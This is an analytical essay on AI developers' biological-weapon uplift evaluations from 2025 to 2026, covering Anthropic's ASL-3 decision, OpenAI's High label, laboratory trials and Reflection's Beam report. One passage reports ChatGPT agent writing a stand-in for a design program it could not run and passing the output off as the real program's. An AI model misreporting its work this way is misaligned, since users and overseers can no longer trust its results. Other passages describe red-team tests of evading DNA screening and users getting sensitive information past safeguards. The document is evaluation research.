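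The most important test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans using a detailed scheme. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released on the same day as Opus 4), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. An earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an uplift of 1.53 times under the same marking scheme. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

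Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic gave the Opus 4 and control scores as plus or minus 13 points but did not explain what the 13 measures. If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 4 times, a range that includes 2.8 but not 5. On the same assumptions, a 38-point gap between the two groups would almost never arise by chance. If the 13 points are standard errors instead, the gap is borderline statistically significant.

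The upper line of 5 times, however, was probably impossible to reach. Epoch AI pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. Unless scores could exceed 100%, which Anthropic didn't specify, this trial could clear the model or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that the model was dangerous.

The table gives the lines Anthropic set for its other main tests and Opus 4's results.

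| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | Beat them on 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
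| Defeating DNA suppliers' security checks | One complete success | None |

These results are mixed. Only one figure is above a rule-in threshold, and the scores on the two long virology tasks are for the best of five attempts. On the questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable. Opus 4 scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had its predecessor, which Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards.

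Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, along with critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. None of this shows that Opus 4 could get a science graduate to a working weapon, but the trial and the virology scores together make it hard to be sure that it couldn't.

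### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic had partly made its decision before it had these results. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary and expected to need practice. The tests on Opus 4 gave it further reasons, but somewhat weaker evidence would probably have led to the same decision.

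In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections" of ASL-3. It said it would continue testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. In the system card, it said it could not rule out that the model was above the threshold. These statements are consistent because Anthropic had not shown that the model was either above or below the threshold.

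Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said that its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But under the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as over the line when it can't show otherwise, the safeguards became compulsory once testing failed to clear Opus 4. Anthropic would therefore have to show that the model is below the threshold before withdrawing them, which it wouldn't have to do if they were optional.

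Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in Billy Perrigo's Time article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, adding that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unclear whether a model could help a novice terrorist.

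Kaplan also told Perrigo, more alarmingly, that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He didn't describe the modelling. In the system card, Anthropic mentions a probabilistic model for estimating real-world risk from test scores, but it publishes no numbers from the model and says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Readers can't check Kaplan's claim about pandemic viruses, so it deserves less weight than his claim that the company couldn't rule the risk out.

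The most visible new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt vetted researchers. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers and applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

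Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without these protections, so it wasn't applying them to every model. But Sonnet 4's scores on the two long virology tasks, 55% and about 64%, fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic says a model needs more evaluation. Anthropic cleared it anyway because its uplift was lower and Deloitte considered it clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic acknowledged was probably less capable. So "can't rule it out" was a judgement about the whole body of evidence, and another company could have drawn the line between the two models somewhere else.

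### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a tool that operates a web browser, and could also run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI based its decision on accumulated improvements, not on any single result. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, the new one was a little better, and several improvements that each look minor can together take a model over the threshold.

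The agent's results on the automated tests were unremarkable. On 350 questions about virology problems, it scored no higher than earlier models, all of which had beaten the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, which OpenAI used as its expert consensus score.

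SecureBio, which also helped develop some of Anthropic's tests, had eight people examine a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found it roughly as good as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it was better. On ten very difficult questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI wrote that the agent "significantly outperformed" o3. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get at least four right about one time in twenty, so the difference is probably real, but ten questions is very little data.

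In another exercise, the agent couldn't run a biological design program, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's. An expert might catch that, but a novice probably wouldn't.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent's wrong details could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice willing to persist.

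The system card's most direct evidence about novices was this set of expert opinions about how they would do. OpenAI reported no trial with a control group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, credits only Anthropic with one. The comparison evidently covers only recent models, since it omits OpenAI's hundred-person experiment from January 2024. OpenAI therefore based its precaution in 2025 on benchmarks and expert judgement, whereas its reassuring verdict in 2024 had rested on a controlled study.

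In August OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, with the same caveat.

### How the burden of proof moved

In January 2024, researchers at RAND and OpenAI started by assuming that a chatbot makes no difference, and asked whether their data were strong enough to overturn that assumption. Anthropic's policy instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, by counting a notably more capable new model as over the line until the company has data strong enough to clear it.

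The same trial can fail to show that a model helps and also fail to rule out a worrying amount of help. Suppose a trial estimates that people with a model score between 0.9 and 4 times as well as people without one. That range includes 1, so a researcher in 2024 would have reported no statistically significant uplift. It also includes 2.8, Anthropic's threshold, so a developer using that threshold couldn't rule out a worrying uplift. Both readings are correct, so the verdicts of summer 2025 don't directly contradict those of January 2024. The later verdicts also concerned much stronger models. OpenAI had argued for something like this change of standard in its 2024 study.

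The evidence had also changed. By the 2024 standard, Anthropic's own trial probably found a significant effect on written plans, which RAND's had not. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) called the company's results "an important update" to RAND's earlier experiment, which it described as similar in design.

The two designs were similar in outline, but RAND's teams had seven weeks and models that often refused to answer, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model with research tools and no safeguards. A short deadline favours anything that saves time. These conditions must explain some of the difference between the two results, but nobody can tell how much. Anthropic's successive results of 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 are better evidence that models were improving, because the task and marking scheme stayed the same. But each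 figure comes from a different small group of people.

OpenAI called its agent High mainly because the burden of proof had changed. On most tests, the agent scored close to models that OpenAI had not called High, and the company had no new comparison between people with and without a model.

The two decisions also did not independently confirm each other. SecureBio and Signature Science, another consultancy, had worked on biological tests for both companies, and OpenAI acknowledged in its framework that it had adopted reporting practices similar to Anthropic's. If the shared testers tended to overestimate what a high score means, both companies would have made the same mistake.

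Moving the burden of proof also makes the labels less informative. Once models beat experts on a benchmark, developers can no longer use it to show that a model is below the line, and Epoch AI found that most of the public benchmarks had reached or were nearing that point. A developer that follows Anthropic's rule will therefore eventually treat every leading model as over the line, whether or not the models help attackers, unless it finds harder tests.

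The rule also has no effect on a developer that doesn't test. According to Epoch AI in June, xAI had published nothing about whether it evaluated its models for biological risk. Google DeepMind had reported some evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 80% of its biological tests were benchmarks, compared with about 40% of Anthropic's. A reader who ranked companies by their labels alone could easily conclude that the companies that tested most thoroughly had the most dangerous models.

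Journalists and commentators often reported the precaution as a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices making known threats. That is how the level is defined, but OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence the model met it. An article in Lawfare called Opus 4 the first model "to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons", then explained that Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out.

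### The charge of hype

A company that launches a product with a warning about biological weapons gets attention. Fortune wrote that ChatGPT agent might make it easier to create spreadsheets, book travel and, "just maybe", build a biological weapon. The warning makes the product look powerful, and the company looks responsible for having added safeguards. It is fair to suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these benefits.

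The publicity alone isn't evidence of Anthropic's motive, because a sincerely worried company would have issued much the same warning. The safeguards' effect on its business is better evidence. Classifiers block some legitimate users by mistake and use extra computing power, and Claude was competing directly with ChatGPT and bringing in more than $2 billion a year. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and expected mistaken blocks to affect only a narrow range of use. Still, these drawbacks make a pure publicity stunt unlikely, though publicity may have made the decision easier.

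The companies' documents are stronger evidence against the charge of exaggeration. A company that wanted to exaggerate would have little reason to announce that it hadn't determined whether its model was dangerous, or to publish experts' complaints about the model's serious mistakes. Kaplan's remark about COVID is closer to hype, because he gave no figures to support it and the article put it near the top.

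A related suspicion is that developers raise the alarm to win regulation that suits them. In its September post, Anthropic did call for developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic already published both, so such a rule would have been easier for it to follow than for some rivals. But the rule would also have made the companies' claims easier to check, which someone spreading false alarms wouldn't want.

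The more serious objection is that the tests don't measure the real risk. Epoch AI's two reviewers examined the biological evaluations of eight developers and concluded that they do "not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons". For example, the protocol questions in LAB-Bench ask a model to spot errors deliberately added to a published protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Outsiders couldn't inspect some of the other tests. Anthropic published neither its marking scheme nor its reasons for choosing 2.8 and 5, and the reviewers doubted that the need to keep dangerous information secret could explain every omission. They also thought the tests barely covered the need for well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

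Yet Epoch AI judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. A low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, and by 2025 the scores were high. The reviewers also noted that developers may have a reason not to exaggerate risk, since a company that under-tests its models avoids the trouble of safeguards. Both points seem right. Because high scores on these tests are weak evidence of either danger or safety, they don't support the headline "AI can help build a bioweapon", but taking precautions is still reasonable.

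*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, went further and praised OpenAI for choosing the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk". That defence works while safeguards are narrow and impose little burden, but it would be much weaker if the same reasoning led companies to withhold ordinary biology help from students and researchers.

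In a September post, Anthropic addressed the sceptics' claim that a novice would fail for lack of laboratory skill, whatever a chatbot told them. It disclosed a small pilot from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures in a laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage. But all eight did surprisingly well, and Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

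The pilot is weak support for that. The procedures were basic, so doing them well is little evidence of being able to do difficult ones, and the control group did too well for any advantage from Claude to show. If the result did carry over to harder work, practical skill would not be much of a barrier. The danger would then be greater than the sceptics think, but some of it would exist without AI, and a chatbot would add risk mainly by supplying the knowledge and planning that people still lacked. Anthropic made no strong claim for the pilot, and it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial to get a better answer.

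### The charge of complacency

Other critics thought the companies were doing too little and had made their promises easier to keep. On the day of the Opus 4 launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the company's first policy, from September 2023, had promised to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had now released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, but its current policy did not define ASL-4.

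A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy does describe the kind of help to state weapons programmes that would call for ASL-4. But the 2023 promise also covered tests to warn that a model was getting close, and Lovely found none specified in the new policy. On safeguards, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to need ASL-4 standards and planned to add more information later. The company had kept part of the promise and revised the rest, a change it mentioned in a marked-up document linked from its website but not in the main list of changes.

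One reader asked Lovely whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. Precautionary classification lets the company take credit for acting as if the line has been crossed while leaving it unclear whether the duties attached to crossing it apply. Anthropic didn't use the defence the reader suggested in its replies to Lovely, and it would be a poor one, because Anthropic's rule is to act as though the threshold has been crossed.

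Anthropic's change to its security rules is harder to excuse. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security has to stop. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people with inside access who work for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but Lovely, replying to a reader who had raised it, thought it was a more significant retreat than the one he had written about.

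Lovely seems right about that, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves the standard covers just before it first had to meet that standard, which makes it look as though it fitted the standard to what it could achieve. Perhaps no company could have stopped a sophisticated insider in 2025, in which case the new wording was more honest than the old. But Anthropic could have made that argument openly and given outsiders more than eight days to respond.

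Perrigo noted more broadly that the company itself judges whether it is following its policy and faces no outside penalty if it isn't. The company can also rewrite the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five further versions between February and July 2026.

OpenAI attracted less criticism of this kind, but its own documents give grounds for some. It based the July decision on the possibility that a series of small steps had already carried its models over the line. SecureBio found the agent roughly equal to o3 on tasks that didn't depend on searching many sources, and o3 had been on sale since April without the High label. If caution was right for the agent, it was nearly as right for o3, particularly as o3 could also search the web. OpenAI might answer that the agent's ability to find and combine obscure sources decided the matter, and SecureBio's testers did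 think this ability would be especially useful to an attacker. That is a fair reason to treat the two products differently, but it rests partly on ten questions. A company that had been warning since February that its models were on the cusp could reasonably have put the safeguards in place one release earlier.

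## December 2025 to late 2026: laboratory trials and stronger models give a split answer

When Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on their new models in mid-2025, neither company knew how much those models would help a beginner in a laboratory. Two research teams published results the following winter, and neither found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. But another team found that models made novices several times more accurate on computer-based biology tests. Then stronger models arrived, and Anthropic began to warn about well-resourced attackers as well as novices.

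### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues published the smaller laboratory trial in December 2025. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, who had never done laboratory work. Over about three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure in biology. Five people had the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

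On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have it. Those who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that after two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five in the internet group had finished. But they describe only one additional success in the internet group, which would make two of five, so one of these figures must be wrong.

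Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. With groups of five, the gap needed to be at least four people to reach the usual 5% significance level. Staff also gave guidance to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped the internet group finish. Some users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. The result is consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues write, but also with no uplift.

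### 153 novices, eight weeks

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran a trial fifteen times as large. From late June to late August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

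The participants had five tasks, which together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

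The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under ASL-3 safeguards. Participants used them without the safety classifiers, so the trial was the most direct test yet of whether the 2025 models could do what their developers feared.

The trial was also unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used a model. The team blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, and only four of the group's 76 members later reported occasionally using AI to study. The team relaxed the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but before anyone knew which group had done better. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found. The forum's representative advised on the design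 but had no authority over it.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine people therefore finished, though some summaries have claimed that nobody did. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

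The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. In a separate survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

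### Why both sides cite it

Sceptics can point out that models didn't increase the number of people who finished, even though participants had eight weeks, a free laboratory and models without classifiers. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models grew less confident that the models were helping, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. Neither spending more time with a model nor uploading more photographs to it predicted success at growing cells.

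People who are worried can point to the results on individual tasks. About 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

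These findings are weaker than they look. The p-value of 0.025 comes from one of several tasks and would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing all of them. The 22 steps aren't independent evidence, because people generally had to complete one step before starting the next, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

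Pooling gives a more precise answer, but it assumes that the models help to a similar degree with each task. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The pooled result is better treated as a reasonable estimate than as a pass-or-fail test of the models.

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not make novices much more likely to finish complex laboratory work, but that those who had them did modestly better. Each side tends to quote only half of that conclusion. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported the low completion rates and the participants' preference for YouTube, but not the pooled estimate.

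If 6.6 novices in 100 finish the core sequence unaided, the pooled ratio of 1.32 means that only about two more in 100 would finish with a model. The upper limit of 2.62 is slightly below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its trial of Opus 4, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic was scoring written plans. The laboratory trial doesn't support the idea that mid-2025 models made novices capable of this work, but it can't exclude a doubling of their success rate. It also doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions before the results existed.

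The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy equipment, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. If models help mainly with planning and acquiring materials, the trial would have missed that help. But a novice outside the study would do worse than the participants did if those steps are hard even with a model.

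### Fourfold gains at a screen

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did design tasks in silico, meaning on a computer, with no laboratory work. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

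The study used eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer computational tasks, usually one each. Most of the evidence on written tests therefore comes from only ten people, although each answered many questions.

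The comparison with experts was also uneven. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some of the novices had tested language models before, and a few found some of the questions online.

The headline ratio also needs care, because novices without a model get few answers right on tests this hard. If the internet group had scored 5%, a 4.16-fold gain would mean a score of about 21%, with most answers still wrong. Zhang and colleagues also describe a gain of about fourfold on one test as the most extreme case. An overall average can't be larger than the most extreme case, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently.

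Even so, the gain remains, because the lower end of the interval is well above 1. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people weren't getting the best out of the models. That may be right, but it also suggests that the tests were measuring a kind of help that requires no understanding, since a person can paste a question into a chatbot, copy the answer and receive the model's score.

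### Why the results don't contradict each other

Both teams used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference can't come from one team having much better AI. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since one interval ends at 2.62 and the other begins at 2.63. The studies measured success at different tasks.

Hong and colleagues give one likely reason why test scores overstate a model's usefulness to novices. A model can complete a written test by itself, but in a laboratory it can only advise the novice, who still has to spot the problem, describe it and carry out the advice.

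Hong's results don't fit very well with the idea that models supply knowledge but not practical skill. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and on judging cells by eye. They helped much less with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. People who used them for that task asked for their materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

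So part of the gap between on-screen and laboratory results came from errors in the models' advice, which a better model could avoid. Hong and colleagues mention that developers have since released specialised biology systems that make fewer such mistakes. If they are right, a later model might help novices considerably more in the laboratory even if the novices' practical skills stay the same, though the study's own result can't show how much more.

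### Five hundred plans

Written attack plans fall between test questions and laboratory work. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published a trial of such plans that was much larger than any before it. They tested a model that had not yet been released and had 527 non-experts write plans for a fictional attacker, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

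In the biology part, 45 people wrote a plan using only a search engine and then revised it with the model the next day. Another 45 used only a search engine, and 49 used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. The plans that people wrote with the model's help were not clearly better overall, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that there was no material uplift. Yet reviewers rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as equal to an expert's, above the 10% warning line that Gupta and colleagues had set.

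The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. This rule protects against false alarms, but a model that greatly helped people write new plans and did nothing for people revising old ones would still be judged to give "no material uplift". The effects on new and revised plans went in opposite directions in at least one of the four areas.

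The biology groups were large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between people who started with the model and people who had none, though after correction the difference would have to be larger. The study was far more sensitive than RAND's, which had twelve teams, but it could still have missed a modest effect. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the reviewers' estimates of success were informed guesses.

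### From novices to experts

In December 2025 OpenAI was still describing a new model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, much as it had described its models ten months earlier. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule the danger out, but it applied them to Opus 4.6 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", according to Transformer. Anthropic repeated, however, that it didn't know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

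Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people than about novices. Red-team exercises on Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were consistent with this view. The models sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices, partly by agreeing with their mistakes.

Anthropic tested experts for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in spring 2026. In the trial, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a difficult virology project. Those working with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

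This is a clearer result than any controlled study had produced for experts, and much clearer than OpenAI's inconclusive result with GPT-4 in 2024. However, the other group scored only 1.7 times as high as the internet group, and the ratio could not have been large. If the internet group earns 0.37 of the marks, even perfect plans from the other group would give a ratio of only 2.7. That is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had used as its lower warning line a year earlier, so by that standard a trial like this can't show that the benefit to experts is dangerous, even if it shows that they benefit.

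*Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card's risk tests, gives the average number of critical errors in the plans: 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview, 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is generally stronger than Opus 4.5, so its worse result suggests that differences of about one error between such small groups are mostly noise. Mythos Preview's lead over both is larger and more likely to be real. But no participant produced a complete plan, and in a separate exercise involving a catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

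### Two thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 for help with making new ones. They roughly match the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework. A model could reach CB-1 by explaining published work reliably and fixing people's mistakes. To reach CB-2, it would have to contribute unpublished scientific ideas or help experts find them.

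According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a companion page to the unofficial summary, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1 because it gave specific information that saved experts time. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, because it reasoned poorly about new science, proposed needlessly complicated designs and was bad at telling which ideas were feasible. Experts who tried to misuse the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, described as a "force multiplier", and none gave the top rating.

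Saving an expert time is a real benefit, but a different one from enabling a novice to do something they couldn't do before. If a model cuts a trained virologist's project from six months to four, the number of people able to do the project stays the same. The risk rises only if lack of time had stopped someone, or if the expert can now make more attempts. The case for CB-1 rests largely on what experts did with the model, so it is weaker evidence about amateurs, who were the main concern of the 2023 warnings.

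In June 2026, Anthropic reported on a stronger model, Mythos 5. It again treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic made for Opus 4 in 2025, when it only declined to rule out such help. But it is about a different group, people who already have money and probably expertise, and a version without the protections that ordinary users would meet. It is also the company's own judgement. A state laboratory that employs specialists may work faster with such a model, while a lone novice could still get stuck on the laboratory work, as most of Hong's participants did.

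Tests for new weapons are also harder to design than tests for known ones. Researchers can grade a plan for a known procedure against published work, but a discovery has no published answer, so they have to rely on expert opinion or related scientific tasks. If a model fails such a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Anthropic apparently added no new automated tests for CB-2 between late May and September, when its next Mythos model came out.

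### What the official assessments add

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported in 2025 that models had overtaken specialists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems. It also found that models with tools such as web search could increasingly do the computer-based parts of sensitive laboratory work, such as designing feasible procedures. Both findings concern what models can do, and they agree with the results of the Virology Capabilities Test and Zhang's study.

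The International AI Safety Report 2026, the latest edition of the review that Yoshua Bengio leads, also records that models outperform experts on tests of virology and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues cite it for the view that researchers have hardly studied whether this helps people do better laboratory work. Neither assessment sides with the sceptics or the alarmed overall. Official reviewers can only summarise the trials that exist, and in early 2026 Hong's was the only laboratory trial with more than ten participants.

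### Beam, and a conclusion from twenty people

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) drew a firmer conclusion from much less evidence. Anyone can download Beam, so the quality of its pre-release testing matters more than it would for a model that stays on a company's servers.

Reflection recruited 20 people with no education in science or technology beyond school level and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which Gopal's team had also used in 2023. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

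| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

(The Beam group's highest score follows from its mean, since only one person scored above zero.)

Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. It concluded from this that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

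This trial doesn't show whether the models helped, because nobody worked without one. Most people scored zero, which could mean that the models were useless to them or that five hours was too short for anyone. An internet-only group would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but if it had also scored zero, the exercise would have been too hard to detect a modest benefit.

The average also obscures the result that should have worried Reflection most. A safety test of this kind is partly meant to find the rare person who does well, and one untrained person in ten scored more than half the maximum, assuming the maximum was 100. That person may have been unusually able, or may have known how to use the model. Even if one in ten Beam users could do the same, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. The trial therefore gives very little evidence for the slight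 safety advantage over Kimi K3 that Reflection claimed for Beam.

Refusals may also have affected the scores. In another test, Beam refused about 65% of dangerous biology requests, a higher rate than all but one of the 12 other open models Reflection tested. Reflection doesn't mention turning refusals off for the trial. Developers can cheaply retrain an open model to stop refusing, as Gopal and colleagues showed, so low scores from people using the guarded version wouldn't measure how much a modified version could help an attacker.

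Beam scored high on knowledge tests, including 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, the best of the 13 models. A score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. Reflection nevertheless rated the biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material increase relative to comparable open models. That may well be correct, because an attacker who couldn't download Beam could download Kimi K3 instead. But the rating doesn't measure how much help these open models provide compared with the internet alone.

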